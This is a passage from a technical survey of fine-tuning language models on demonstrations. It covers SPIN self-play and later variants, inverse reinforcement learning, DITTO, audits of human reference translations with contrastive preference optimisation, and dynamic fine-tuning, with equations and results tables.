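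A larger $\beta$ slows the decline without changing where it ends. With $\beta$ at 2, the model goes from 90% to 82%, then 77%, then 73%. A smaller $\beta$ makes the exact update overshoot. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in every round but the last, and at that value one exact update would take the model past 70% to about one good answer in 81,000. The next would overshoot even further in the other direction. Exact updates converge only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Real training stops long before the exact minimum because it makes two passes through the data with a very low learning rate, so the formula is a good guide to the direction in which SPIN moves a model but not to how far it moves.

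Changing only the labels would reverse the outcome. Suppose a judge compares the two answers in each pair and, when one is good and the other flawed, picks the good one 90% of the time. With $\beta$ still at 1, the model's odds of answering well would rise from 9:1 to 81:1, so it would answer well about 99% of the time.

### SPIN's results

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from those dialogues for self-play. They call the demonstrations human-annotated, although ChatGPT wrote them. They evaluated the model mainly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. One of the tests, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

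| Stage | Average | Gain | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 59.34 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 59.93 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 |

Another pass of SFT over the dialogues lowered the average to 57.23, so SPIN gained something from the demonstrations that more SFT did not. SPIN also beat a DPO model that averaged 61.31 after training on about 62,000 pairs compared by GPT-4.

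Smaller training steps could also explain the shrinking gains, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model approaching its ceiling. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for rounds 3 and 4 and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for round 4, and both changes make each round's step smaller. DPO on the GPT-4 comparisons, applied after round 4, raised the average to 64.05 and TruthfulQA from 54.90 to 60.07, so the network could still improve when trained on information that the demonstrations did not provide.

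The sample answers suggest that the model sometimes copied the form of a demonstration without its substance. One prompt is about how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no current data and refers the user to official statistics. After round 3, the model gives the same disclaimer but then cites a 2019 PwC report for a growth forecast of 2.3% a year. The paper does not check whether that report exists.

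### More stable methods with the same target

Later experiments ran SPIN for longer and found that the model can get worse. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports training Mistral 7B for five rounds, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for Zephyr-7B. The first paper also introduced a replacement for SPIN called SPACE, and the second introduced one called T-SPIN. The figures are averages over ten tests. The papers used different tests, so only columns for the same model are comparable.

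| Round | Mistral, SPIN | Mistral, SPACE | Zephyr, SPIN | Zephyr, T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 40.07 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 39.84 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 41.14 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 40.92 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 40.62 | 43.47 |

SPIN peaks in round 3 on both models. Zephyr then declines overall, but it keeps getting better at following instructions while it does worse on knowledge. Between rounds 3 and 5, its IFEval score rises from 14.46 to 22.88 and its MMLU score falls from 57.74 to 53.59.

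Both papers attribute the instability to SPIN's reliance on the gap between two answers. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two terms in the margin cancel, so the loss is $\log 2$ for any policy and the pair provides no training signal. Long answers are rarely identical, however. When only the distributions match, Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that leaving the policy unchanged is still optimal. The overshoot at small values of $\beta$ could be another cause of the instability, but neither paper tests for it.

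SPACE replaces the comparison with a separate yes-or-no question about each answer, namely whether it is a demonstration. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) + \log \sigma\big(-r(x,y')\big)\right], \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

This loss raises a demonstration's probability and lowers the probability of the model's own answer, each independently of the other. Under SPIN, the implicit rewards of both fell during training, and the margin grew only because the reward of the model's answers fell faster. SPACE is clearly more stable, but the paper proves that its optimum is also $p_{\text{data}}$ and that a model that reaches it stays there, so the model that answered well 90% of the time would still end up at 70%.

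T-SPIN adds a third answer, from the model as it was before self-play. Training ranks the demonstration above the current model's answer, and the current answer above the original one, so some signal remains when the first two become alike. T-SPIN also drops the reference model and uses the log-probability itself as the reward, because implicit reward measures how much an answer's log-probability has changed from the reference model's. Suppose a demonstration's log-probability rises from −60 to −55 while that of the model's own answer falls from −40 to −41. The demonstration now has the higher implicit reward, yet the model's answer is still $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, times as likely. In the SPIN run, nearly half of the training pairs had this kind of mismatch.

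Without a reference model, however, the exact optimum is no longer $p_{\text{data}}$. In T-SPIN's first round, when only the demonstration and the model's answer count, the best policy under the default settings is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t$. For the 90% model, this makes the odds of a good answer 7/3 divided by 9, a probability of only 21%. Actual training does not go nearly that far, as the table shows, but the method does not protect against a demonstrator who is worse than the model.

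Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, explain what these methods have in common. In adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics, one component learns a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other trains the learner to score well on that reward. The game ends when no reward can separate the two. SPIN does the same with a single network, because the implicit reward lets the policy play both parts. For $\beta$ of at least 1, the paper proves that each exact round shrinks the remaining distance to the demonstrators:

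$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Repeated rounds therefore bring the model arbitrarily close to the demonstrators' level but not beyond it. Li and colleagues conclude that the imitation target limits capability, and that this kind of self-play cannot keep improving a model indefinitely. They also note that a demonstration is sometimes no better than the model's answer, or partly worse, which makes the preference label misleading.

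Their own method, SPIF, sets a target reward of 0.5 for demonstrations and −0.5 for the model's answers, to keep rewards from growing without limit. They compared it with the others after three rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples. The scores are averages of four multiple-choice tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
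| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN and SFT score almost the same on all three models, as one might expect of methods with the same optimum. The strongest model gains least from every method, and a six-round run of SPIF on the 4-billion-parameter model levelled off after round 3. Both findings are consistent with a ceiling, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT's level sets it, because the paper gives no ChatGPT scores for comparison. Multiple-choice scores are also a poor measure of writing, so a 2025 model's written answers could have declined towards the level of a 2023 chatbot's without affecting this table.

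### Learning a reward from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might seem to offer a way past the ceiling, since its aim is to recover the goal behind the demonstrations. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply it to fine-tuning. They search for the reward function whose best policy, under the usual KL penalty, makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. The paper shows that this is equivalent to

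$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta} + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

where $y$ is the demonstration and $\tilde y$ is the policy's own answer. Training alternates between two steps. One raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers that of the model's answers, and the other trains the policy on the new reward. The preference for demonstrations is the same as in SPIN, and a version of the method that keeps the reward inside the policy turns out to be closely related to it.

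The IRL method can still be gentler than SFT. In the paper's example there are three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the dataset contains only the third. SFT gives that answer a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, the IRL solution gives it

$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2 + e^{R/\beta}}.$$

With $R$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the demonstration's share is 79%, and the other two answers have about 11% each. If the demonstration were the 1887 paragraph and one of the other answers had the right date, the model would still give the right date about 11% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the demonstration's share is 99.99%, and the model would almost never give the right date.

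The difference comes from the limit on the reward. If rewards could take any value, some reward function would make the demonstrators' distribution optimal, and the search would select it because no other fits the demonstrations better. A tight limit keeps the policy near the reference model. For the model that answers well 90% of the time, a ratio $R/\beta$ of 0.5 would stop the decline at about 85%. The limit helps here only because the reference model is better than the demonstrators. It would hold back a weak model that had a lot to learn from them.

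Li and colleagues trained models on only the preferred answers in a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. On test pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones. The IRL models did the opposite, although their training didn't include the rejected answers either and used the model's own samples as the inferior examples. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the IRL approach raised the average from 59.47 to 61.03, a smaller gain than SPIN's, but the two papers used different training setups.

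### How a model can beat its demonstrators

The ceiling proofs describe the distribution that training produces, but developers can change that distribution before sampling from it. They usually set a temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. As $T$ approaches zero, the model comes closer to always making its most likely choice.

Suppose 70% of demonstrators answer each question correctly and the rest all make the same mistake. A model that matches the distribution of their answers is right 70% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, and 84% of the time at 0.5. Near zero it is always right, because the correct answer is the most common one on every question. The model is then more accurate than any of the demonstrators, each of whom is right only 70% of the time.

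In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models to predict moves in human games, using only games by players rated up to a set limit. The models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500 when they nearly always chose the most likely move. Weak players make different blunders but tend to agree on sound moves, so choosing the most common move filters out many of the blunders. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not play above that level, which the researchers attribute to its less varied data.

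*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a 2025 follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, adds other routes. In one, the model learns which demonstrators are reliable on which subjects. If a historian gets dates right and an engineer gets loads and stresses right, a model that learns from both can beat each of them on an exam covering both subjects.

Low-temperature sampling does not remove errors that the demonstrators share. If all the demonstrators in the first example were right on the same 70% of questions and made the same mistake on the other 30%, the model would also be right 70% of the time, at every temperature. When most demonstrators share a misconception, choosing the most common answer makes the model repeat it more consistently. UltraChat is especially prone to this problem because all its answers come from ChatGPT. Low-temperature sampling can remove ChatGPT's occasional slips, but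 if ChatGPT usually gets a fact wrong, the wrong version is also the most common one in the data.

Low-temperature sampling doesn't justify training a strong model on weaker demonstrators either. At a temperature of 0.5, the model that SPIN lowered from 90% to 70% accuracy would be right 84% of the time, while the original model would be right 99% of the time.

### When the demonstrations define what is wanted

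SPIN's labels are most defensible when the demonstrator is also the judge. Someone who wants help with email may prefer their own abrupt two-line style to anything a chatbot would write, even if most readers would choose the chatbot's version. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for such cases. It needs fewer than ten demonstrations, which the user can write from scratch or produce by editing a model's drafts. The reward is one person's preference, and the paper assumes that their demonstrations maximise it.

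DITTO begins with a short run of SFT on the demonstrations and then samples many answers from the model as training goes on. It uses three kinds of pairs:

- In 70% of them, the demonstration beats an answer from the current model.
- In 20%, the demonstration beats an answer from an earlier version of the model.
- In 10%, a later version's answer beats an earlier version's.

DITTO trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. Unlike SPIN, it keeps the reference model fixed after SFT, so that a handful of examples cannot pull the model too far. The last kind of pair assumes that the model improves from one version to the next, which Shaikh and colleagues say they usually observed but cannot guarantee.

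In tests on particular authors' writing, DITTO's win rate with Mistral 7B was 11 percentage points above SFT's and 20.2 points above SPIN's. In another study, 16 people edited emails drafted by GPT-4, and the model was trained on the finished versions. DITTO's win rate was 12 points above SFT's, 23.9 points above that of a model with the examples in its prompt, and 27.9 points above that of prompts the participants wrote themselves. Sixteen people is a small sample, but the advantage over SFT is about the same in both settings.

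The paper also argues that DITTO can do better than the demonstrator, and gives a condition that guarantees it. In the notation used here, with $\hat\pi$ for the trained policy, $\pi^*$ for the ideal one and $J^*$ for the best achievable value of reward minus KL penalty, the condition is

$$J^* - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r] > \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

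The exact solution of the RLHF objective implies that the expected reward of $\hat\pi$ equals $J^*$ minus the right-hand side. The condition is therefore just the claim that the trained policy has a higher expected reward than the demonstrations. This is the result it was meant to guarantee, so it gives no reason to expect that result. The condition also cannot hold if the user's demonstrations maximise the reward, as the method assumes, because no policy can then have a higher expected reward.

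That assumption is usually close enough to the truth for style, but it is less safe for the facts in the same email. If a user's sample gives the wrong day for a meeting, DITTO will rank it above a model's version with the right day, just as SPIN would. But a user with fewer than ten samples can check every one before training, which nobody did for the 50,000 ChatGPT answers in the SPIN experiments.

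## Human reference translations that rate below model translations

ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations in the UFT and SPIN experiments, so a newer model could easily write better ones. Professional translations seem much safer to copy, because a trained person writes each one and the source text determines most of what it should say. Researchers call such a translation a reference, because they use it both as a training target and as the standard for grading other translations.

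In summarisation, raters preferred model outputs to human-written references in an early study, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The references were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A model trained only to imitate these summaries won 43% of comparisons against them, while a model a tenth of its size, trained on people's comparisons of summaries, won 61%. The smaller model's summaries were longer, which helped, but after an adjustment for length, raters still preferred summaries from a larger model trained the same way to the references about 65% of the time. On news articles, raters even preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary.

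### The FLORES-200 audit

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, looked for the same problem in translation. They took 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a widely used set of professional translations, for each direction between English and five other languages (German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian). Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated each reference alongside a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B, a smaller translation model that had learned from some of the FLORES-200 references. Both scoring models learned from people's ratings of translations and can score a translation against its source without a reference.

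| Direction | Translation | KIWI-XXL | Beats the reference | XCOMET | Beats the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Reference | 85.31 | | 88.82 | |
| Into English | ALMA-13B | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| Out of English | Reference | 87.85 | | 94.42 | |
| Out of English | ALMA-13B | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

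Both models' translations into English score well above the references on average. GPT-4's XCOMET average is almost six points higher, but its translations score higher in only 54% of the comparisons, so a minority of very low-scoring references probably accounts for much of the gap. The references have higher averages for translation out of English, though each model's translations still outscore more than a third of them.

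The paper's example is a Chinese sentence about Michel Martelly and Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. The English reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", uses the abbreviation without explanation, although the Chinese gives the council's full name. GPT-4 and ALMA-13B both spell out the name, and Xu and colleagues judge both translations better than the reference.

In this example, the human error is in the text that the audit treats as the source. FLORES-200 consists of English sentences from Wikimedia sites and versions of them in other languages by hired translators. When researchers use the dataset to test translation into English, the "reference" is therefore the original and the "source" is the translation. The English sentence means that Haiti was on its fifth electoral council in four years under President Martelly. The Chinese translator wrote instead that Martelly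 had been selected for the council five times. GPT-4 repeated that mistake, and ALMA-13B added another by having the council select him.

The low scores for translation into English therefore show that the two texts in a pair often match poorly, and the problem may be in either text. For translation out of English, the references really are human translations, and they scored higher on average than the translations from both models.

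Xu and colleagues also scored human references from the 2021 and 2022 test sets of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which avoid this problem because their sources are original texts. ALMA-13B's translations into English still outscored those references, but by much less than the audit alone suggests. The margins were 1.4 points on KIWI-XXL and 1.0 on XCOMET, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on FLORES-200.

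### Learning to leave things out

Whoever made the mistake, the Martelly pair is a bad training example. SFT on it teaches the model to write only an abbreviation where the Chinese has the full name. One such pair has little effect, but if many references omit details that their sources include, the model learns to omit details when it translates.

The correction is strongest for a model that already does better than the reference. At each point in a sentence, the model computes a raw score for every possible next token, and SFT raises the score of the reference's token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. If the model would have written the bare abbreviation half of the time, this factor is 0.5. If it would have done so only 5% of the time, the factor is 0.95, so a model that nearly always spells out the name is pushed almost twice as hard towards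 dropping it.

Xu and colleagues argue that SFT limits a model to the quality of its data, much as the ceiling proof shows for self-play. In practice a model can exceed that limit, as ALMA-13B did when it learned to translate from human references and still scored higher than the English references in the WMT test sets. It had also learned from a lot of ordinary text, and choosing likely wordings can filter out individual translators' mistakes.

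### Contrastive preference optimisation

In the paper's remedy, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), the human reference can rank below a model's translation. For every source sentence, Xu and colleagues scored the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA-13B's by averaging each one's KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores. They used the highest-scoring version as the preferred translation $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected translation $y_l$, and discarded the third.

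The human reference rated highest of the three translations for 17% of sentences in the German pairs, 20% in the Chinese, 24% in the Icelandic, 25% in the Russian and 27% in the Czech. If the three translators were equally good, each would rate highest a third of the time. SPIN would have labelled the reference as the winner for every sentence.

The training loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

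The first term is the DPO loss without its reference model, which is unrelated to the reference translations. Omitting that model roughly halves the memory and computation DPO needs. The second term is ordinary SFT on the preferred translation.

The SFT term is necessary because the first term, like SPIN's loss, can fall while both translations become less likely. Suppose both translations start with a log-probability of −20, and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the paper. If training lowers the preferred translation to −30 and the other to −60, the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the preferred translation is now 22,000 times less likely. The SFT term rises by 10, so the total loss goes up and training avoids that outcome.

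CPO still assumes a perfect demonstration. To justify dropping the reference model, Xu and colleagues prove that the first term of their loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss with an ideal reference model. The proof assumes that this ideal model gives the preferred translation a probability of 1, and the SFT term trains the model toward the same probability. So CPO treats whichever translation the metrics scored highest as perfect, instead of always the human one. This is an improvement as long as the metrics pick better translations than always choosing the human one would.

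### What the rejected translations add

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B and trained 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model, on roughly 22,000 examples. To test whether better targets were enough by themselves, they also ran SFT on the same preferred translations and DPO on the same pairs. The scores are averages over the five languages in the WMT 2021 and 2022 test sets.

| Translation | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET |
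|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.10 | 85.77 | 83.47 | 92.85 |
| GPT-4 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 83.83 | 93.23 |
| ALMA-13B | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| + SFT on preferred translations | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| + DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| + CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

For translation out of English, SFT on the better targets lowered both scores slightly, while CPO raised KIWI-XXL by 3.1 points and took the model past GPT-4. For translation into English, SFT on the better targets achieved about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% of its gain on XCOMET. This difference makes sense because the original references scored worst in English, so the model had the most to gain there from replacing them.

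The choice of rejected translation also matters. Xu and colleagues replaced the real rejected translations with copies of the preferred ones that had words deleted and swapped at random. For translation from English, the gain on KIWI-XXL fell from 3.1 points to 0.5. This suggests that the model learned little from avoiding obvious garbling, and that most of the gain came from comparing two fluent translations, one of which the metrics scored a little lower.

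When the team added the SFT term to DPO, its results improved substantially in both translation directions and could come close to CPO's, though it needed more compute. DPO's poor result without that term therefore does not mean that comparisons work only with CPO's particular formula. None of these runs always treated the reference as the better translation, so they do not measure how much of the gain comes from allowing another translation to be preferred.

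### Checking the metrics

KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were used both to select the training data and to evaluate the trained model, so a model could score well by learning whatever these metrics overvalue, without translating any better.

Xu and colleagues checked for metric bias in several ways. Choosing the training data with KIWI-XXL alone also raised XCOMET scores, and choosing it with XCOMET alone also raised KIWI-XXL scores. But the two metrics come from the same family and may miss the same errors. BLEURT, a metric from outside that family, rose by 0.8 points for translation into English and 1.0 for translation out of English. They also argue that if metric bias were easy to exploit, SFT and DPO would have gained from it too, and neither did when translating out of English. This argument is weak because a method that learns more from the data could also learn more of the metrics' biases.

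BLEU, an older metric that counts short word sequences shared with the reference, instead fell from 31.87 to 27.03 for translations out of English and barely changed for translations into English. We would expect a drop if the model stopped imitating the references' wording, but also if its translations got worse, so BLEU can't show whether quality declined.

In the best check, four bilingual raters scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6. Each rater scored 100 sentences without knowing which model had produced which translation. The average score was 4.86 for ALMA-13B and 5.16 for the CPO model. The CPO model's translation was better for 37.5% of sentences, worse for 22.2% and tied for the rest. This is decent evidence that CPO improved the model in this one direction, but the raters never saw the human references, so their scores don't show how good the references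 are.

### Human references against newer systems

WMT annotators often grade the human reference alongside the competing systems. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the WMT campaigns from 2022 to 2024 in which experts marked individual errors. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. The best placing in 2024 was second of 15 systems, for Japanese to Chinese. For English to German, two human references came sixth and ninth of 19.

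The share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87%. A reference with errors can still be better than the models' translations. In the 2022 English-to-Chinese campaign, experts found errors in 86% of the reference's segments but still ranked it first of 13. Copying that reference would have improved every competing model but also taught it mistakes, much like the Eiffel Tower paragraph with the wrong date.

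Every set of references contained additions that the source did not support, and most sets contained fragments left in the source language. Wrong names of people, places or organisations made up between 3% and 15% of reference errors in the three campaigns that counted them separately. Wrong names can be hard for an automatic filter to catch. Kim and colleagues had XCOMET score translations using a reference, then changed a few names in that reference. When they made the fewest changes, the score rose instead of falling in 38% of cases. Xu and colleagues ran XCOMET without references, so this result does not measure the error rate in their labels, but it suggests that the metric could miss a wrong name.

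In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that human references were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the references in ten. The table gives human ratings out of 100 for six of the pairs. Different annotators worked on different languages, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

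| Language pair | Human reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 87.2 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |

The quality of the demonstrations evidently depends on the language, and perhaps on the translation agency, since WMT used several. A developer who trained on the Icelandic references would be copying the best translations available, but the Russian references rated below the output of nine systems. Kocmi and colleagues add that the annotators' taste may count against human translations, and that these translations had not been edited as thoroughly as a published book would be.

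A translation researcher re-annotated 40 Serbian documents and found that the official annotators had missed plainly wrong words and marked correct passages as errors. Gemini still made fewer errors than the human translator. But especially natural and idiomatic passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, compared with about 3.5% in Gemini's.

The last column of the table is relevant to CPO. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for all six pairs, but human annotators did not rank it first in any. Its developers had used XCOMET and a language-model judge as training signals, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest may explain the discrepancy. It was still the best of the small open models in ten language pairs, so training on metric scores can produce a good translator, but the metric then no longer reliably measures the translator's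 quality.

Automatic judges can also underrate human translations. Before the human evaluation, the WMT organisers had two language models grade 13 of the references. The Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic references got the second- and third-lowest grades, yet human annotators ranked each alone in first place for its language pair. In a CPO dataset built with those judges, the best demonstrations might have been labelled as rejected.

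### Editing translations instead of writing them

A person can also supply a demonstration by correcting a model's draft. WMT (2026) describes the references for its latest quality-evaluation task as machine translations that people edited or that an automatic process selected and reviewed.

Edited translations rank higher in early results, but those results come from an automatic judge. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini mark errors in this year's entries. Human-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, and human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. Both kinds were available for Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, and in both pairs the edited version ranked first and the other fifteenth. Editing may produce more polished text, or the judge may mark down the freer wording of translations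 written from scratch. The paper leaves that question to human evaluation.

People tend to prefer a human edit to the machine's draft. In a quality check on one company's localisation data, *LocQE* (2026) reports that annotators preferred the human version 61% of the time and the machine translation 14% of the time. Labelling the human version as better would thus be right in about four of every five cases where the annotators had a preference, which may be good enough for training. But even people who can see the model's answer and are trying to improve it sometimes make it worse.

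Edited translations also show how hard it is to trace a model's errors to its demonstrations. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) studied English-to-German translation at the software company SAP, where one English term can have many approved equivalents. "Transfer" has 27, depending on whether it refers to goods, data or a phone call. They ran SFT on about 124,000 translations in which a human editor had replaced one approved term in a machine draft with another. In tests, the model chose an approved term 94.4% of the time but the editor's term only 53.7% of the time. In 34.4% of cases it made the same wrong choice as the machine draft, even though it had been trained on the corrected versions.

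The model cannot have copied those mistakes from its targets. More likely, some terms lead different translation systems to the same error. This could also explain an error that appears in both a dataset and the model trained on it, so a match alone does not prove copying. Comparing a model trained on flawed references with one trained on corrected versions of the same sentences would distinguish copying from this shared tendency.

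Berger and colleagues then added preference training, with the editor's version as the preferred translation and the draft as the rejected one. With their best combination of losses, the model produced the exact term 56.3% of the time, but extra SFT on just the words of the terms reached 56.1% without any rejected translations. The contrast that helped so much in CPO added almost nothing here. This may be partly because editors differ in which approved term they use, so another editor would have made some of the model's "wrong" choices.

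## Expert solutions in reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Many maths problems have one correct final answer, which a program can check quickly. Reinforcement learning on such problems rewards the model for each attempt that passes the check. Developers often add expert solutions, mostly written by a stronger model, and can run these through the same checker before rewarding them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lacks this step. Mathematically, it amounts to reinforcement learning that rewards the model for copying the demonstration, whether or not its answer is correct.

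### The reward inside supervised fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, the model samples a response and training raises that response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. On average, the model's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. SFT takes no samples and simply follows $\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$ for the demonstration $y^*$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply and divide by the response's probability to rewrite this as an average over the model's own responses:

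$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$, which is 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, takes the place of the reward. Unified fine-tuning explicitly gives demonstrations a score of 1 in its loss, and SFT implicitly gives them the same reward, in both cases without checking them.

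The fraction is an extra weight, equal to 2 for a demonstration with a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 for one with a probability of 0.001. Wu and colleagues argue that such weights make the gradients excessively large and lead the model to memorise rare examples. The 1,000 overstates the effect, because the model would sample that demonstration only once in 1,000 tries, which cancels the weight. But ordinary reinforcement learning gives unlikely text very little influence, and SFT removes that reduction. SFT pushes on a token with probability $p$ in proportion to $1-p$, as in the translation case, while reinforcement learning with the same reward pushes on average in proportion to $p(1-p)$.

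| Token's probability | Weight $1/p$ | Push under SFT | Average push under reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Suppose a model nearly always dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and gives 1887 once in 1,000 answers. Training on the annotator's paragraph, which gives 1887, pushes the model toward that wrong date almost as strongly as possible.

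### Weighting tokens by the model's confidence

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), the correction that Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \text{sg}(p_j)\,\log p_j\Big], \qquad p_j = \pi(y^*_j \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1})$$

Here sg means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. The push on each token becomes $p(1-p)$, as in the last column of the table, so the push towards 1887 falls by a factor of 1,000. DFT still gives every unchecked demonstration a reward of 1, and uses the model's own confidence as a stand-in for quality.

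This works well in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath dataset and averaged their accuracy on five tests.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

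The derivation does not fully explain these gains. Under the derivation, each solution should be weighted by the probability of its whole text, which is tiny. If every token in a 200-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability below one in a billion. With whole-solution weights, the smallest Qwen model scored 15.75, about the same as before training. Only token-by-token weighting helped. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", so part of the benefit may come from not forcing the model to adopt someone else's phrasing.

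DFT also cannot distinguish an error from a correction. If the model has learned that the tower dates from 1887 and the demonstration correctly gives 1889, DFT barely trains on the correct date. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised a model's accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

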